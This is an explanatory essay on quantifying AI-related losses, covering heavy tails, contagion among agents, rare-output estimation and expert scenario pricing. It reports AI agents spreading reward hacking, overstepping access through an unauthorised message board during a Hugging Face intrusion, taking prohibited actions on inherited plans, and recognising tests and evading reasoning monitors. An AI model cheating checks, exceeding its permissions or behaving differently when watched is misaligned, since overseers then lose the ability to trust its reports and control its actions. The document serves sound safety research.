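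Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove a general version of this in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Both are economists in the US Federal Reserve system, writing in their own names. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5% of years. As the number of companies grows, the expected shortfall per company approaches the expected loss, here $10,000, if failures are independent, but stays at $200,000 if the companies share a flaw.

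These losses are correlated, meaning they happen together because they share a cause, but their total does not follow a power law. It has two possible values and a maximum of $10 billion. A power law could appear if the number of affected users varied enough from one flaw to the next. For example, if flaws struck software products at random and the number of users per product followed a power law, as company sizes roughly do, losses would have the same power-law tail, up to a limit set by the largest product.

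The market for AI models is more concentrated than that. If three providers share over 80% of deployments, the largest of them must have at least 27%. (*Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the 80% a share of deployments in one place and a share of the market in another.) Plausibly, flaws in individual applications would cause a range of small and medium losses, and flaws in a major model would cause a separate cluster of very large ones. A curve fitted to the small and medium losses would not reveal that cluster.

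The CrowdStrike outage shows how such a loss can arise. Microsoft estimated that the faulty update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total, but they included machines at airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then the machines had crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

A flaw in an AI model might be easier to fix. Most companies use models that run on the provider's servers, so the provider can correct the fault once for everybody. In 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, about a week after releasing it. Providers also maintain several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider.

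On the other hand, a faulty AI agent may go on producing plausible but wrong answers, which are harder to notice than a computer crash, so the flaw could do damage for much longer than 78 minutes. Backups also give little protection against weaknesses that several providers share, such as an attack technique that works on every model or a flaw in a protocol that nearly all agents use. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, researchers have demonstrated attacks of this kind, but none has caused a major loss.

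### Spread from agent to agent

AI agents increasingly read each other's work and act on it, so a fault can also spread without a common cause. Nagaraj and Lee describe this with a standard model of epidemics on networks. Its key quantity is the branching ratio, the average number of further agents that each affected agent passes the fault to. This equals the average number of links per agent multiplied by the chance that a link transmits the fault.

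| Branching ratio | Average outbreak | Chance that an outbreak exceeds 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 agents | practically zero |
| 0.9 | 10 agents | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | keeps growing with the size of the network | about 1 in 40 |
| 1.5 | a fixed share of the network | 58% |

These figures are for a very large network and a single starting point. At a branching ratio of exactly one, outbreak sizes follow a power law with a tail exponent of 0.5, up to the size of the network. The inputs are mild, so the heavy tail comes entirely from the spreading. When the ratio is well below one, outbreaks die out quickly. When it is above one, an outbreak either dies out early or reaches a large share of all agents (58% of them at a ratio of 1.5), with little in between. Contagion therefore produces a power law only when the ratio is near one.

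There is some reason to think that designers could push networks towards the point where errors multiply. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, point out that links help agents check each other's answers but also spread mistakes. In their example, agents that are right 65% of the time must each hear from 16 others before a majority vote is right 90% of the time. If agents readily adopt false claims, 16 links may already be too many to keep errors from multiplying. They also ran a small test with six copies of the model Grok 4.3. The average number of agents that adopted a false claim directly from the first agent rose from 0.67 to 1.67 as links per agent rose from two to five. The test had only six agents and 36 tasks, so it shows the direction of the effect but not where real systems lie.

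Agents can also amplify each other's behaviour. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's models, each agent adds to its own harm a fraction λ of the average harm done by the others. This multiplies the average harm by 1/(1−λ), which is 2 when λ is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. A constant λ raises losses without making them more erratic. But agents might defer to each other more under time pressure, so λ could vary. If it sometimes came arbitrarily close to one, the multiplier would have a tail exponent of about one, like the loss in the first version of Perrier's model. Nagaraj and Lee consider only two values of λ, both below one, and their numbers are illustrative.

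*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence on contagion. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. He told them not to write code just to get past the tests, and to report any task they could not complete.

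In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each network, one planted agent always cheated, 64 planted agents were always honest, and the others could see the latest code of six neighbours. On one problem, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

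Contagion probably does not explain all of that difference. At first only six agents, about 3% of those free to choose, could see the planted cheater, so most of the initial 11% must have started cheating for other reasons. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing only honest teammates fail the test. A smaller experiment gives cleaner evidence that exposure matters. Adding one accepted cheat to the shared record raised cheating from 44% to 96%.

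The effect also depended on the task and the model. On a second problem in the network experiment, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid's results show how cheating spreads among agents but almost nothing about how severe the harm would be. The experiments recorded only whether each agent cheated, counted every cheat equally, and never put the code to use. The loss from an outbreak is the number of affected agents multiplied by the damage each one does, and the experiments measured only the first factor. If 30% of agents cheat on code that nobody uses, the loss is zero, but a single cheat in a power grid's software could do great damage.

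*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines ideas that agents pass on to each other, and gives a little information about both factors. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones and often softened as agents retold them. When agents running on Gemini 3 Flash adopted an ideology of AI supremacy, only one trial in 20 went as far as sending a command to the cloud system that hosted them. The researchers call the risk real but currently limited.

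Bad behaviour may also have spread between AI agents outside the laboratory. In 2026, OpenAI agents working on separate tasks used an unauthorised message board to exchange information, including during an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, it is "not yet clear" how strongly bad behaviour spread between them, because agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

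In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how agents behave when they take over work that has already gone wrong. Agents took prohibited actions in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of cases where they inherited another agent's harmful plan. This supports the idea that a rare first failure could spread widely, but the researchers say they did not demonstrate a cascade.

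### What could thin the tail

How heavy the tail is depends partly on how fast somebody stops the damage. In the terrorism model, plots grow until the authorities uncover them. The same model can describe cyberattacks, with defenders in place of the authorities and damage in place of the potential death toll. Suppose the damage doubles every hour and defenders stop an attack after one hour on average. The tail exponent is then 1.44. If AI helps attackers double the damage every half hour while defenders take just as long to stop them, the exponent falls to 0.72 and the mean becomes infinite, unless something caps the loss. If AI speeds up both sides equally, the exponent does not change.

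Exponential growth also ends when an attack has reached everything it can reach. An agent that can move at most $10,000 without approval cannot lose $10 million in one payment. Isolating groups of agents from each other also limits the damage. With a branching ratio of two, a large outbreak reaches about 80% of a network, but only 8% if the network is divided into ten sealed segments. Nagaraj and Lee note that this protection assumes a single starting point. An attacker who can get into all ten segments at once can still reach 80% of the network.

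Patching shortens the life of a flaw, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that AI has an advantage here because developers rebuild much of the technology every few months. But a patch cannot undo a completed payment or the release of a pathogen. Nagaraj and Lee prove that for irreversible harm, only prevention or fewer exposed agents can reduce the worst-case loss, and detection cannot. This follows almost directly from their assumption that detection always comes too late, which fails where a monitor can block an action before it takes effect.

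The timing of containment mattered in Vaid's experiments too. Warnings from honest agents held cheating in the networks to 12%, compared with 30% without them. In teams, 20% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record did not label the cheat as accepted, but 82% did if it was labeled that way. Rejecting a cheat while leaving it visible was only partly effective. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. A shared model may weaken this kind of correction, because agents built on the same model tend to have the same blind spots, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

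### Severity by threat model

These mechanisms suggest a different severity distribution for each threat model. The entries below are judgements based on these mechanisms, with some support from older data on cyberattacks and epidemics.

| Threat model | Likely shape of losses | What limits the largest loss | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | continuous, probably heavy-tailed | what victims own and can transfer | how far AI raises the number and size of thefts |
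| Cyberattack | continuous and heavy-tailed | reach of the shared software, speed of containment | the tail exponent, and whether AI lowers it |
| Failure of critical systems | many small faults, plus a cluster of very large ones | number of users who depend on one model, speed of switching | probability of a shared flaw |
| Biological attack | usually nothing, occasionally an epidemic | world population | probability of success, then the tail exponent |
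| Permanent loss of control | a single event of nearly fixed size | everything there is to lose | probability |

Losses from fraud and cyberattacks can take almost any value, so it makes sense to estimate a tail exponent for them. But AI may affect the two differently. A tool that lets a fraudster contact ten times as many people mainly makes thefts more frequent, and the largest theft tends to be bigger only because there are more of them. If a tool finds a flaw in widely used software, one event can cause losses that would otherwise have taken thousands of separate thefts.

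For critical systems, an analyst would do better to estimate the cluster of very large losses separately than to extrapolate from small faults. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that catastrophes caused by dependence on a few suppliers would cost less than $50 billion, and that AI-enabled bioterrorism would cost more. For comparison, it puts US losses from COVID-19 at about $20 trillion.

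The severity of a biological attack depends mostly on whether the agent is contagious. A toxin harms only the people it reaches directly. A pathogen that spreads between people has a branching ratio, and if this is well above one, the outbreak can reach a large part of the population before immunity or changes in behaviour stop it. Most attempts would probably fail, so the distribution of losses has a large probability of zero loss and a small probability of a loss drawn from something like the historical distribution of epidemics, or from a worse one if the pathogen is engineered.

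Permanent loss of control is the clearest case in which the tail exponent α is the wrong thing to estimate, because there is essentially one size of loss. If losing control killed everyone, the expected annual loss would be the annual probability times the population, as with the particle collider. That is about 800,000 deaths a year at a probability of 1 in 10,000, and 8,000 at 1 in a million. A better estimate of α would not help choose between these figures. The variance is finite, so the randomness is not wild in Mandelbrot's strict sense, although this one event would outweigh every other loss in history.

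Some losses of control, however, are temporary and vary in severity, arguably including the intrusion into Hugging Face. Whether such incidents are evidence about permanent loss of control depends on how it would happen. If an AI system's unauthorised activity grows until somebody stops it, small and large incidents belong to the same distribution, and counting the small ones helps estimate the risk of large ones. If a capable system would instead behave well until nobody could stop it, there would be no smaller incidents beforehand, and the record would look the same whether the probability of permanent loss of control was high or low.

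## Measuring rare harmful outputs in the models themselves

Researchers can rerun an AI model as often as they can afford, which they cannot do with a war. As long as the developer leaves the model unchanged, its answers to a given query follow fixed probabilities, and each answer is an independent draw. Testers can therefore have a stationary process and a long record, which people who study wars and epidemics lack. Even so, the outputs that matter most may be too rare to appear in testing.

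### Why plain sampling falls short

Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in a billion queries. A service that handles two billion queries a day would give that answer about twice a day, but a tester who runs a million queries has only a 0.1% chance of seeing it. If none of the million queries produces the answer, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in a million on its probability, which is 3,000 times the true value. The tester would need three billion queries for a 95% chance of seeing the answer even once, and about 100 billion to estimate its frequency with a standard error of 10%.

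Nobody can read billions of answers, so testers use another model as a judge. If one answer in a billion is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, there will be about 100,000 false alarms for every harmful answer.

### Estimating the risk of a single query

Most safety tests collect only one or a few answers to each of many queries, so they can miss harmful answers that a model gives only occasionally. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, took 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and sent each one 10,000 times to five small, openly available models. They used no jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

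| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model always picks its likeliest next word | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes could inflate the last column. If it wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, 63% of requests would show a "harmful" answer even for a model that never gave one. But even if every flagged answer from Olmo-3-7B were a mistake, the judge would be wrong about once in 50,000 answers. If it errs equally often on the other models, its mistakes could explain only about 18 points of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

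Because 10,000 answers per query are expensive, Angell and colleagues turned to importance sampling, an established technique for rare events. They build an unsafe version of the model, sample from that version, and correct for the difference. To build it, they record the model's internal activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and take the difference between the two averages. This gives a direction associated with refusing, and partly removing it makes the model refuse less often. The estimate from k answers is then

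estimated probability = (1/k) × the sum of h × p/q over the k answers

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, p is the probability that the original model would write that exact answer, and q is the probability that the unsafe version would.

For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives one half the time. If the unsafe version is 5,000 times likelier to write each harmful answer, each one counts as 1/5,000. About 250 of 500 samples from the unsafe version would be harmful. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original rate of 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

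The correction factors p/q can have a heavy tail of their own. If the original model is fairly likely to write some harmful answer that the unsafe version almost never writes, the factor for that answer is very large. The estimate will then usually be too low, and occasionally far too high. Angell and colleagues limit the factors by blending the unsafe version's probabilities with the original model's at each token (a word or part of a word). They can also limit them by letting the original model finish the answer after the first few tokens. With an equal blend and a switch after ten tokens, no factor can exceed 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

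They report that the method matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But 10,000 plain samples are only enough to check fairly large probabilities. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%, and the comparison leaves out queries for which plain sampling found no harmful answers. The method's estimates go far lower. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion, and it would take about 600 billion plain samples to have a good chance of seeing even one such answer.

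### From tested queries to unseen ones

Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each request, without trying to make them more effective. Grok-3 refused four requests on biosecurity, which left 309. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in a million. For one rewording it was 19%, about 200,000 times as high.

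Plain sampling supports the general finding. On a subset of 100 requests, with 100 answers to each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their worst rewordings. A probability cannot exceed one, so its variance across queries is finite, but a few queries can still account for nearly all of the risk.

Testers therefore need to know how bad the worst query in deployment will be. Let F(τ) be the share of tested queries whose probability of a harmful answer is at or below some threshold τ. If n new queries are independent draws from the same source, all of them fall at or below τ with probability F(τ) to the power n. The chance that at least one exceeds it is

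1 − F(τ)ⁿ

Suppose testers evaluate 2,300 queries, and 23 of them have a harm probability above 10%. Then F is 0.99. The chance that at least one new query exceeds that level is 9.6% for ten queries, 63% for a hundred and over 99.9% for a thousand.

When no tested query exceeds the threshold, F is 1 and the formula's forecast is zero however many queries follow. But by the rule of three, up to 0.13% of queries could still exceed the threshold, which would mean a 73% chance that at least one in a set of a thousand does.

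To test the formula, Angell and colleagues split the 7,725 rewordings at random, using 30% to estimate F and treating the other 70% as unseen. They report that the forecasts were reliable but show this in a graph and give no error figure. The test was also fairly easy because each request had 25 rewordings, so the 30% almost certainly included some version of every request. The "unseen" queries were therefore new wordings of requests already evaluated.

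### Extrapolating past the worst tested query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, had already studied the case in which testing turns up nothing bad. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, they used extreme value theory to estimate how risky the worst query would be in a deployment much larger than the test. Statisticians have also applied this theory to terrorist attacks.

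They start with the ten riskiest queries in the test and the probability p that each one produces the harmful output. They assume that −ln(−ln p) has a tail like that of the Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that extreme value theory allows for the largest of many draws. If so, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. They estimate this factor from the ten queries and use it to extrapolate to larger numbers of queries.

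Suppose the worst query in a hundred typically has a p of 1 in 22,000, so that −ln p is 10, and the worst in a thousand has a p of 1 in 150, so that −ln p is 5. Each tenfold increase halves −ln p. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a −ln p of 2.5, which means a p of 8%, and the worst in 100,000 should have a p of 29%. (Jones and colleagues call this a power law, but it relates probability to the number of queries and has no bearing on whether severity follows one.)

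The main test used 100,000 generated queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects, run on four Anthropic models. Forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 queries had to predict the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The baseline was a lognormal curve fitted to −ln p for all the tested queries, where p is the probability that a query produces the harmful output.

| Forecast | Typical error, extreme value method | Typical error, lognormal baseline |
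|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm from the worst query | factor of about 50 | factor of about 250 |
| Share of queries above a high threshold, with almost none in the test | factor of about 6 | factor of about 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output overall | factor of about 20 | factor of about 330 |

These factors are averages on a logarithmic scale. For the worst query, 72% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The typical error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to 22 with 1,000. The extreme value method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, and the lognormal method did so in 72%.

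The lognormal baseline did badly because ordinary queries determine its shape, while the forecast depends on extreme ones. Jones and colleagues could check which curve was right by drawing 90,000 more queries, whereas analysts of wars or data breaches can argue about that question for years.

Jones and colleagues had the budget to run that check only on deployments up to three orders of magnitude larger than the tests, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six. They expect the line to extend that far. But the line, if extended far enough, always approaches a probability of one, so using the method means assuming that some query, however rare, makes the harmful output almost certain. That seems plausible for information a model already has, but less so for a task it cannot do.

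A deployment can be dangerous even if no single query is very risky. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the probability of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues call this probability the aggregate risk. In their main experiments they measured the probability of one prepared sentence, or a keyword in it, because repeated sampling took a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues suggest that their own estimates could replace these proxy measurements.

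### Estimating a risk without finding the bad input

Both methods still have to run the model, and importance sampling also needs an unsafe version that produces the harm in question. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* instead proposes using the model's internal structure to calculate the probability of a catastrophic output, even if nobody can find an input that causes one.

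In its example, a detector flags an action as catastrophic only if the action scores too high in 20 specific directions at once. Suppose that for each direction, analysts find a feature inside the model that causes a high score and is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, all 20 are active with probability (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling.

The answer depends heavily on whether the features are independent. If one common cause switched on all 20 together, the probability could be as high as 1 in 100. A deliberate choice by the model to do harm would be such a cause, and this is the case the center most wants to detect. It argues that a rough estimate would be enough in this case, because a model that sometimes decides to cause a catastrophe will do so far more often than one that could only cause it by accident.

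One version of the method describes the inputs with a bell curve, calculates the mean and covariance of the first layer's activations, uses those to calculate the second layer's, and continues to the output. The center conceded that its methods did not yet beat importance sampling and that it did not know how to build a reliable catastrophe detector. In an October 2025 talk titled *Low probability estimation*, the center's Jacob Hilton reported that methods that treat the model as a black box still did better than methods that analyse its internals, though both beat plain sampling.

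The center then turned to a simpler problem. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study untrained multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, with random weights. Their method tracks the mean and covariance of the activations, along with higher-order terms that measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve. For a simplified version of these networks, they prove that at high precision the computation needed for a given error grows in proportion to the network's width, rather than its square, as with sampling. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did.

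The advantage was larger for rare events. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method sometimes estimated probabilities to within 30% even when they were 100 times too low for sampling to measure with a similar amount of computation. In a million samples, for example, an event with a probability of 1 in 100 million has a 99% chance of never appearing.

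This method does not yet help with real models, because it assumes random weights and ignores the kind of structure that training creates. The inputs in the experiments also came from a known bell curve, and nobody has such a description of what people type into a chatbot. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Michael Winer writes that the center has no good way to detect and describe the structure that training adds, does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of it, and has hardly begun work on real-world inputs.

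Christiano, who returned as the center's executive director in 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. In *Returning to ARC*, he calls the work a gamble and says that if it is going to fail, this may well become clear within 6 to 12 months.

### From the frequency of an output to a loss

Even a perfect estimate of how often a model gives a harmful answer supplies only one factor in the expected loss. The model in the earlier example gives such an answer once in a billion queries, which is 730 times a year on a service with two billion queries a day. If each answer helps a fraudster steal $1,000, the expected loss is $730,000 a year. If instead the answer helps with a biological weapon, one recipient in a million succeeds in using it, and the resulting epidemic costs $1 trillion, the expected loss is $730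 million a year. The frequency is the same in both cases. I invented the dollar losses and the success rate, and no amount of sampling from the model can provide real values for them. The judge's yes-or-no verdict also gives no information about the tail of the losses.

Deployment queries also come from a different source than test queries, and real attackers adapt to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues assume that neither is the case. Someone who knows that a request works once in a thousand tries can repeat it a thousand times, for a 63% chance of success. Once somebody finds a wording that works, thousands of others can copy it, so the queries are no longer independent draws.

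Jones and colleagues also tried their method on ordinary use. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a developer might give a health assistant, and forecast the highest chance that a model would pick a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 when no instructions in the test had pushed that chance above 50%. They caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

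A measured probability also belongs to one version of a model with one set of safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of OpenAI's model, with its external biological filters switched off, that rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. An estimate from the early variant would have been badly wrong for the later one. (The variants with full production safeguards refused throughout.)

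Angell and colleagues tested only single exchanges with small models that do not reason before answering. Harm from an AI agent may instead come from a long series of actions, each of which looks harmless to a judge. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so for most frontier models only the developer could apply it.

### Models that recognise a test

Every method that runs a model assumes it behaves the same way in tests as in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed increased signs of detecting that it was under evaluation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes another finding that the model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

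Suppose an AI system recognises a fraction d of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves at a rate q in all other tests and in real use. Testers will then measure a rate of (1−d) × q. If the system recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate is a hundredth of the real one. Running more tests makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error. Importance sampling does not correct it either, because it estimates how the system behaves on the test queries.

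OpenAI acknowledged part of the problem in September 2026, when it added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also forecast the model's misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with traffic from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Tests that resemble real work should be harder to recognise as tests, which would lower d. They also narrow the gap between test queries and real ones.

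The Alignment Research Center's proposal takes advantage of the tests that a deceptive model fails to recognise. A model that would cause harm at every real opportunity, but mistakes one test in a million for a real opportunity, will misbehave about once in a million tests. Three million samples would probably expose it. If it makes that mistake only once in a trillion tests, sampling is impractical, and an estimate would have to come from the model's internals. The center launched a contest in 2026 to improve its estimation algorithms, for a similar reason. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that a highly intelligent system may not fall for testers' traps, however many they try.

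## Scenarios and expert probabilities

Even a perfect test of a model shows only how the model behaves. Whether that behaviour leads to an epidemic or a long blackout also depends on how people and institutions respond, which nobody can test 10,000 times. For harms with no historical record, analysts must rely on judgement. Some write scenarios and ask underwriters to price them. Others break a route to harm into steps and estimate the probability of each, or ask a panel of experts for the overall probability.

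### Pricing imagined catastrophes

Every year the US Treasury asks insurers how much they would lose in hypothetical terrorist attacks. In one of these data calls, a car bomb explodes at a street corner in Atlanta at 11:00 on a Tuesday morning and scatters radioactive caesium-137. The Treasury specifies the weight of the explosive, the wind speed and the neighbourhoods downwind. Each insurer estimates its losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

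*Dark Speculation*, by Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and three co-authors, proposes a permanent version of this exercise for frontier AI. One group would write detailed narratives of catastrophes, and a separate community of underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. The first group would then combine the estimates, publish them and write the next narrative. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to choose a toxic compound and spreads it in New York subway cars that 5,000 people then ride. The Atlanta exercise is a precedent for only half of the underwriters' job, because the Treasury asks insurers to estimate losses but not probabilities.

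The proposal sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Writing a narrative moves an event from the third group to the second, so underwriters can assign numbers to it. The method can therefore correct an estimate that ignores imaginable events, but it cannot show that the corrected estimate is complete.

The model behind the proposal treats losses as a slow drift interrupted by sudden jumps:

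running total = trend + small random fluctuations − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N)

Each Z is the loss from one catastrophe. Catastrophes arrive at random at a constant rate λ, and N is the number so far. If the average loss per catastrophe is ξ, the expected loss per year is λ × ξ, the usual frequency times severity. Carpenter and colleagues deliberately leave the trend and the fluctuations out of their estimates, which therefore exclude harm that builds up gradually.

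Suppose an analyst who does not speculate systematically gives imagined catastrophes only a fraction π of their proper weight. If the true expected loss is λ × ξ, the analyst's estimate is too low by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. For example, if π is one fifth and the true expected loss is $1 billion a year, the estimate is $800 million a year too low.

The proofs rely on a stronger assumption than this arithmetic needs. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the moments of the loss Z come from a moment-generating function, the average of e^(sZ) for values of s near zero. Its first derivative at s = 0 is the mean, and its higher derivatives there give the other moments. The function exists only if large losses become rare at least exponentially fast. Under a power law, the probability of a loss above z falls only as z^(−α), while e^(sz) grows exponentially, so the average is infinite for every positive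 s, whatever the value of α. It is also infinite for a lognormal. Only the two mild states among Mandelbrot's seven states of randomness satisfy the assumption.

The assumption can be read more loosely, because the paper in one place counts losses as negative numbers, and the function then exists for any distribution of losses. But the formulas still use the variance, which is infinite when α is two or less, so either reading excludes wild randomness in Mandelbrot's strict sense. Carpenter and colleagues nevertheless write that their framework can handle distributions with enormous extremes. That is true of jump processes in general, since the jumps can have any distribution, but not of the version they use in their proofs.

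The formula for the missed loss needs only a finite mean, so the main argument for speculation survives when α is between one and two. The rule for deciding whether another narrative is worth its cost fails in that range because it also uses the variance, which is infinite. Capping the losses makes the variance finite but not very useful. In the earlier example of AI failures with losses capped at $100 trillion, the mean at α = 1 was $18 million, but the standard deviation is about $10 billion. Raising the cap tenfold hardly changes the mean but multiplies the variance by ten, so the rule's result would depend mostly on the choice of cap.

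A narrative precise enough to price is extremely unlikely to come true exactly as written. The chance of a caesium bomb at that corner on that morning was practically zero, so an underwriter would have to estimate the chance of any similar attack and decide what counts as similar. Carpenter and colleagues leave open which details matter for this. Detail can also mislead, because people often judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983.

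Keeping the writers and the underwriters apart should help, since an underwriter with no attachment to a story can give it a probability near zero. But the model assumes that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero, and nobody can check that for catastrophes that have not happened. An AI system that intended harm might also read the published narratives and choose something they do not describe. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some narratives private for this reason. They do not yet give a probability or a loss for any AI scenario.

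### Multiplying the steps to a harm

Causal risk models have produced some numerical estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by Murray's group, covers nine types of attack. One of its four factors, the chance that an attack succeeds, is the product of the probabilities of success at each step, each estimated on the assumption that the previous step succeeded.

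To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers linked the factors to benchmark tasks. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, they asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task. Each expert made 50 estimates, giving for each a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their answers and revised them. For the other eight types of attack, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human expert reviewed the results.

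The AI systems of autumn 2025 raised the expected yearly loss in seven of the nine types. The human experts predicted much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The results from the human experts were also strongly skewed, with the risk below the mean in more than three quarters of the simulations.

The two types in which the expected loss fell are instructive. Part of the explanation is that the simulated experts thought current AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. The rest comes from the tail. Where the baseline range was wide and skewed, the simulated experts often replaced it with a narrower and more symmetric one. The formula used for quantities such as damage is

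mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose that without AI the damage per attack is most likely $1 million but could be anywhere from $100,000 to $20 million, with a mean of $4 million. If an estimator decides that AI raises the most likely damage to $1.2 million but gives a range from $500,000 to $3 million, the mean drops to $1.4 million. The typical attack is worse, but the expected loss is about two thirds lower because the new range leaves out the worst cases.

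The experts' own ranges also set an upper limit on these distributions, so no simulated attack can be much worse than what an expert thought plausible. The researchers concede that damage per attack is likely to have a fat tail, and that modelling the tail separately would probably be more accurate. The simulated spread describes how unsure the experts are about the average yearly loss, not how much losses would vary from year to year. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The method also fails for types of attack that never happen today, because it multiplies the effect of AI by a baseline of zero attackers, which always gives zero.

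*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) sets out a similar product for biological attacks: attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt gets through every stage, times casualties per success. It gives no values for attempts or casualties, so it does not calculate an expected loss, but the formula still helps show what AI could change. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has four stages with success rates of 30%, 20%, 10% and 10%. The chance of completing all four is 0.06%. If AI removed the first barrier completely, that chance would rise 3.3-fold, whereas if AI doubled the success rate at every stage, it would rise 16-fold. The paper warns that AI design tools, automated laboratories and automated DNA synthesis may turn physical barriers into ones that information can overcome, so help at several stages is a realistic concern.

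Errors multiply in the same way. If each of the four rates could easily be three times too high or too low, their product will typically be off by a factor of about nine when the errors are independent, and by a factor of 81 when the experts err in the same direction at every stage.

Severity is even harder to estimate. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (Kim and Potluri, 2025) proposes a score for AI models that is meant to work like expected casualties per incident. It lists attacks since 1975 by agent, with the average casualties per event. The best-known biological attacks of that period are the 1984 salmonella poisonings in Oregon, which made 751 people ill, and the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five. An average of events like these gives no information about attacks with a contagious pathogen, which would account for most of the expected loss.

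### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues took another approach and asked experts for probabilities directly. For each kind of AI risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of severity to show how likely each level was by 2030 if companies and governments took no extra measures. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's answers and reasons anonymously and may revise their own. It ran for three rounds in late 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

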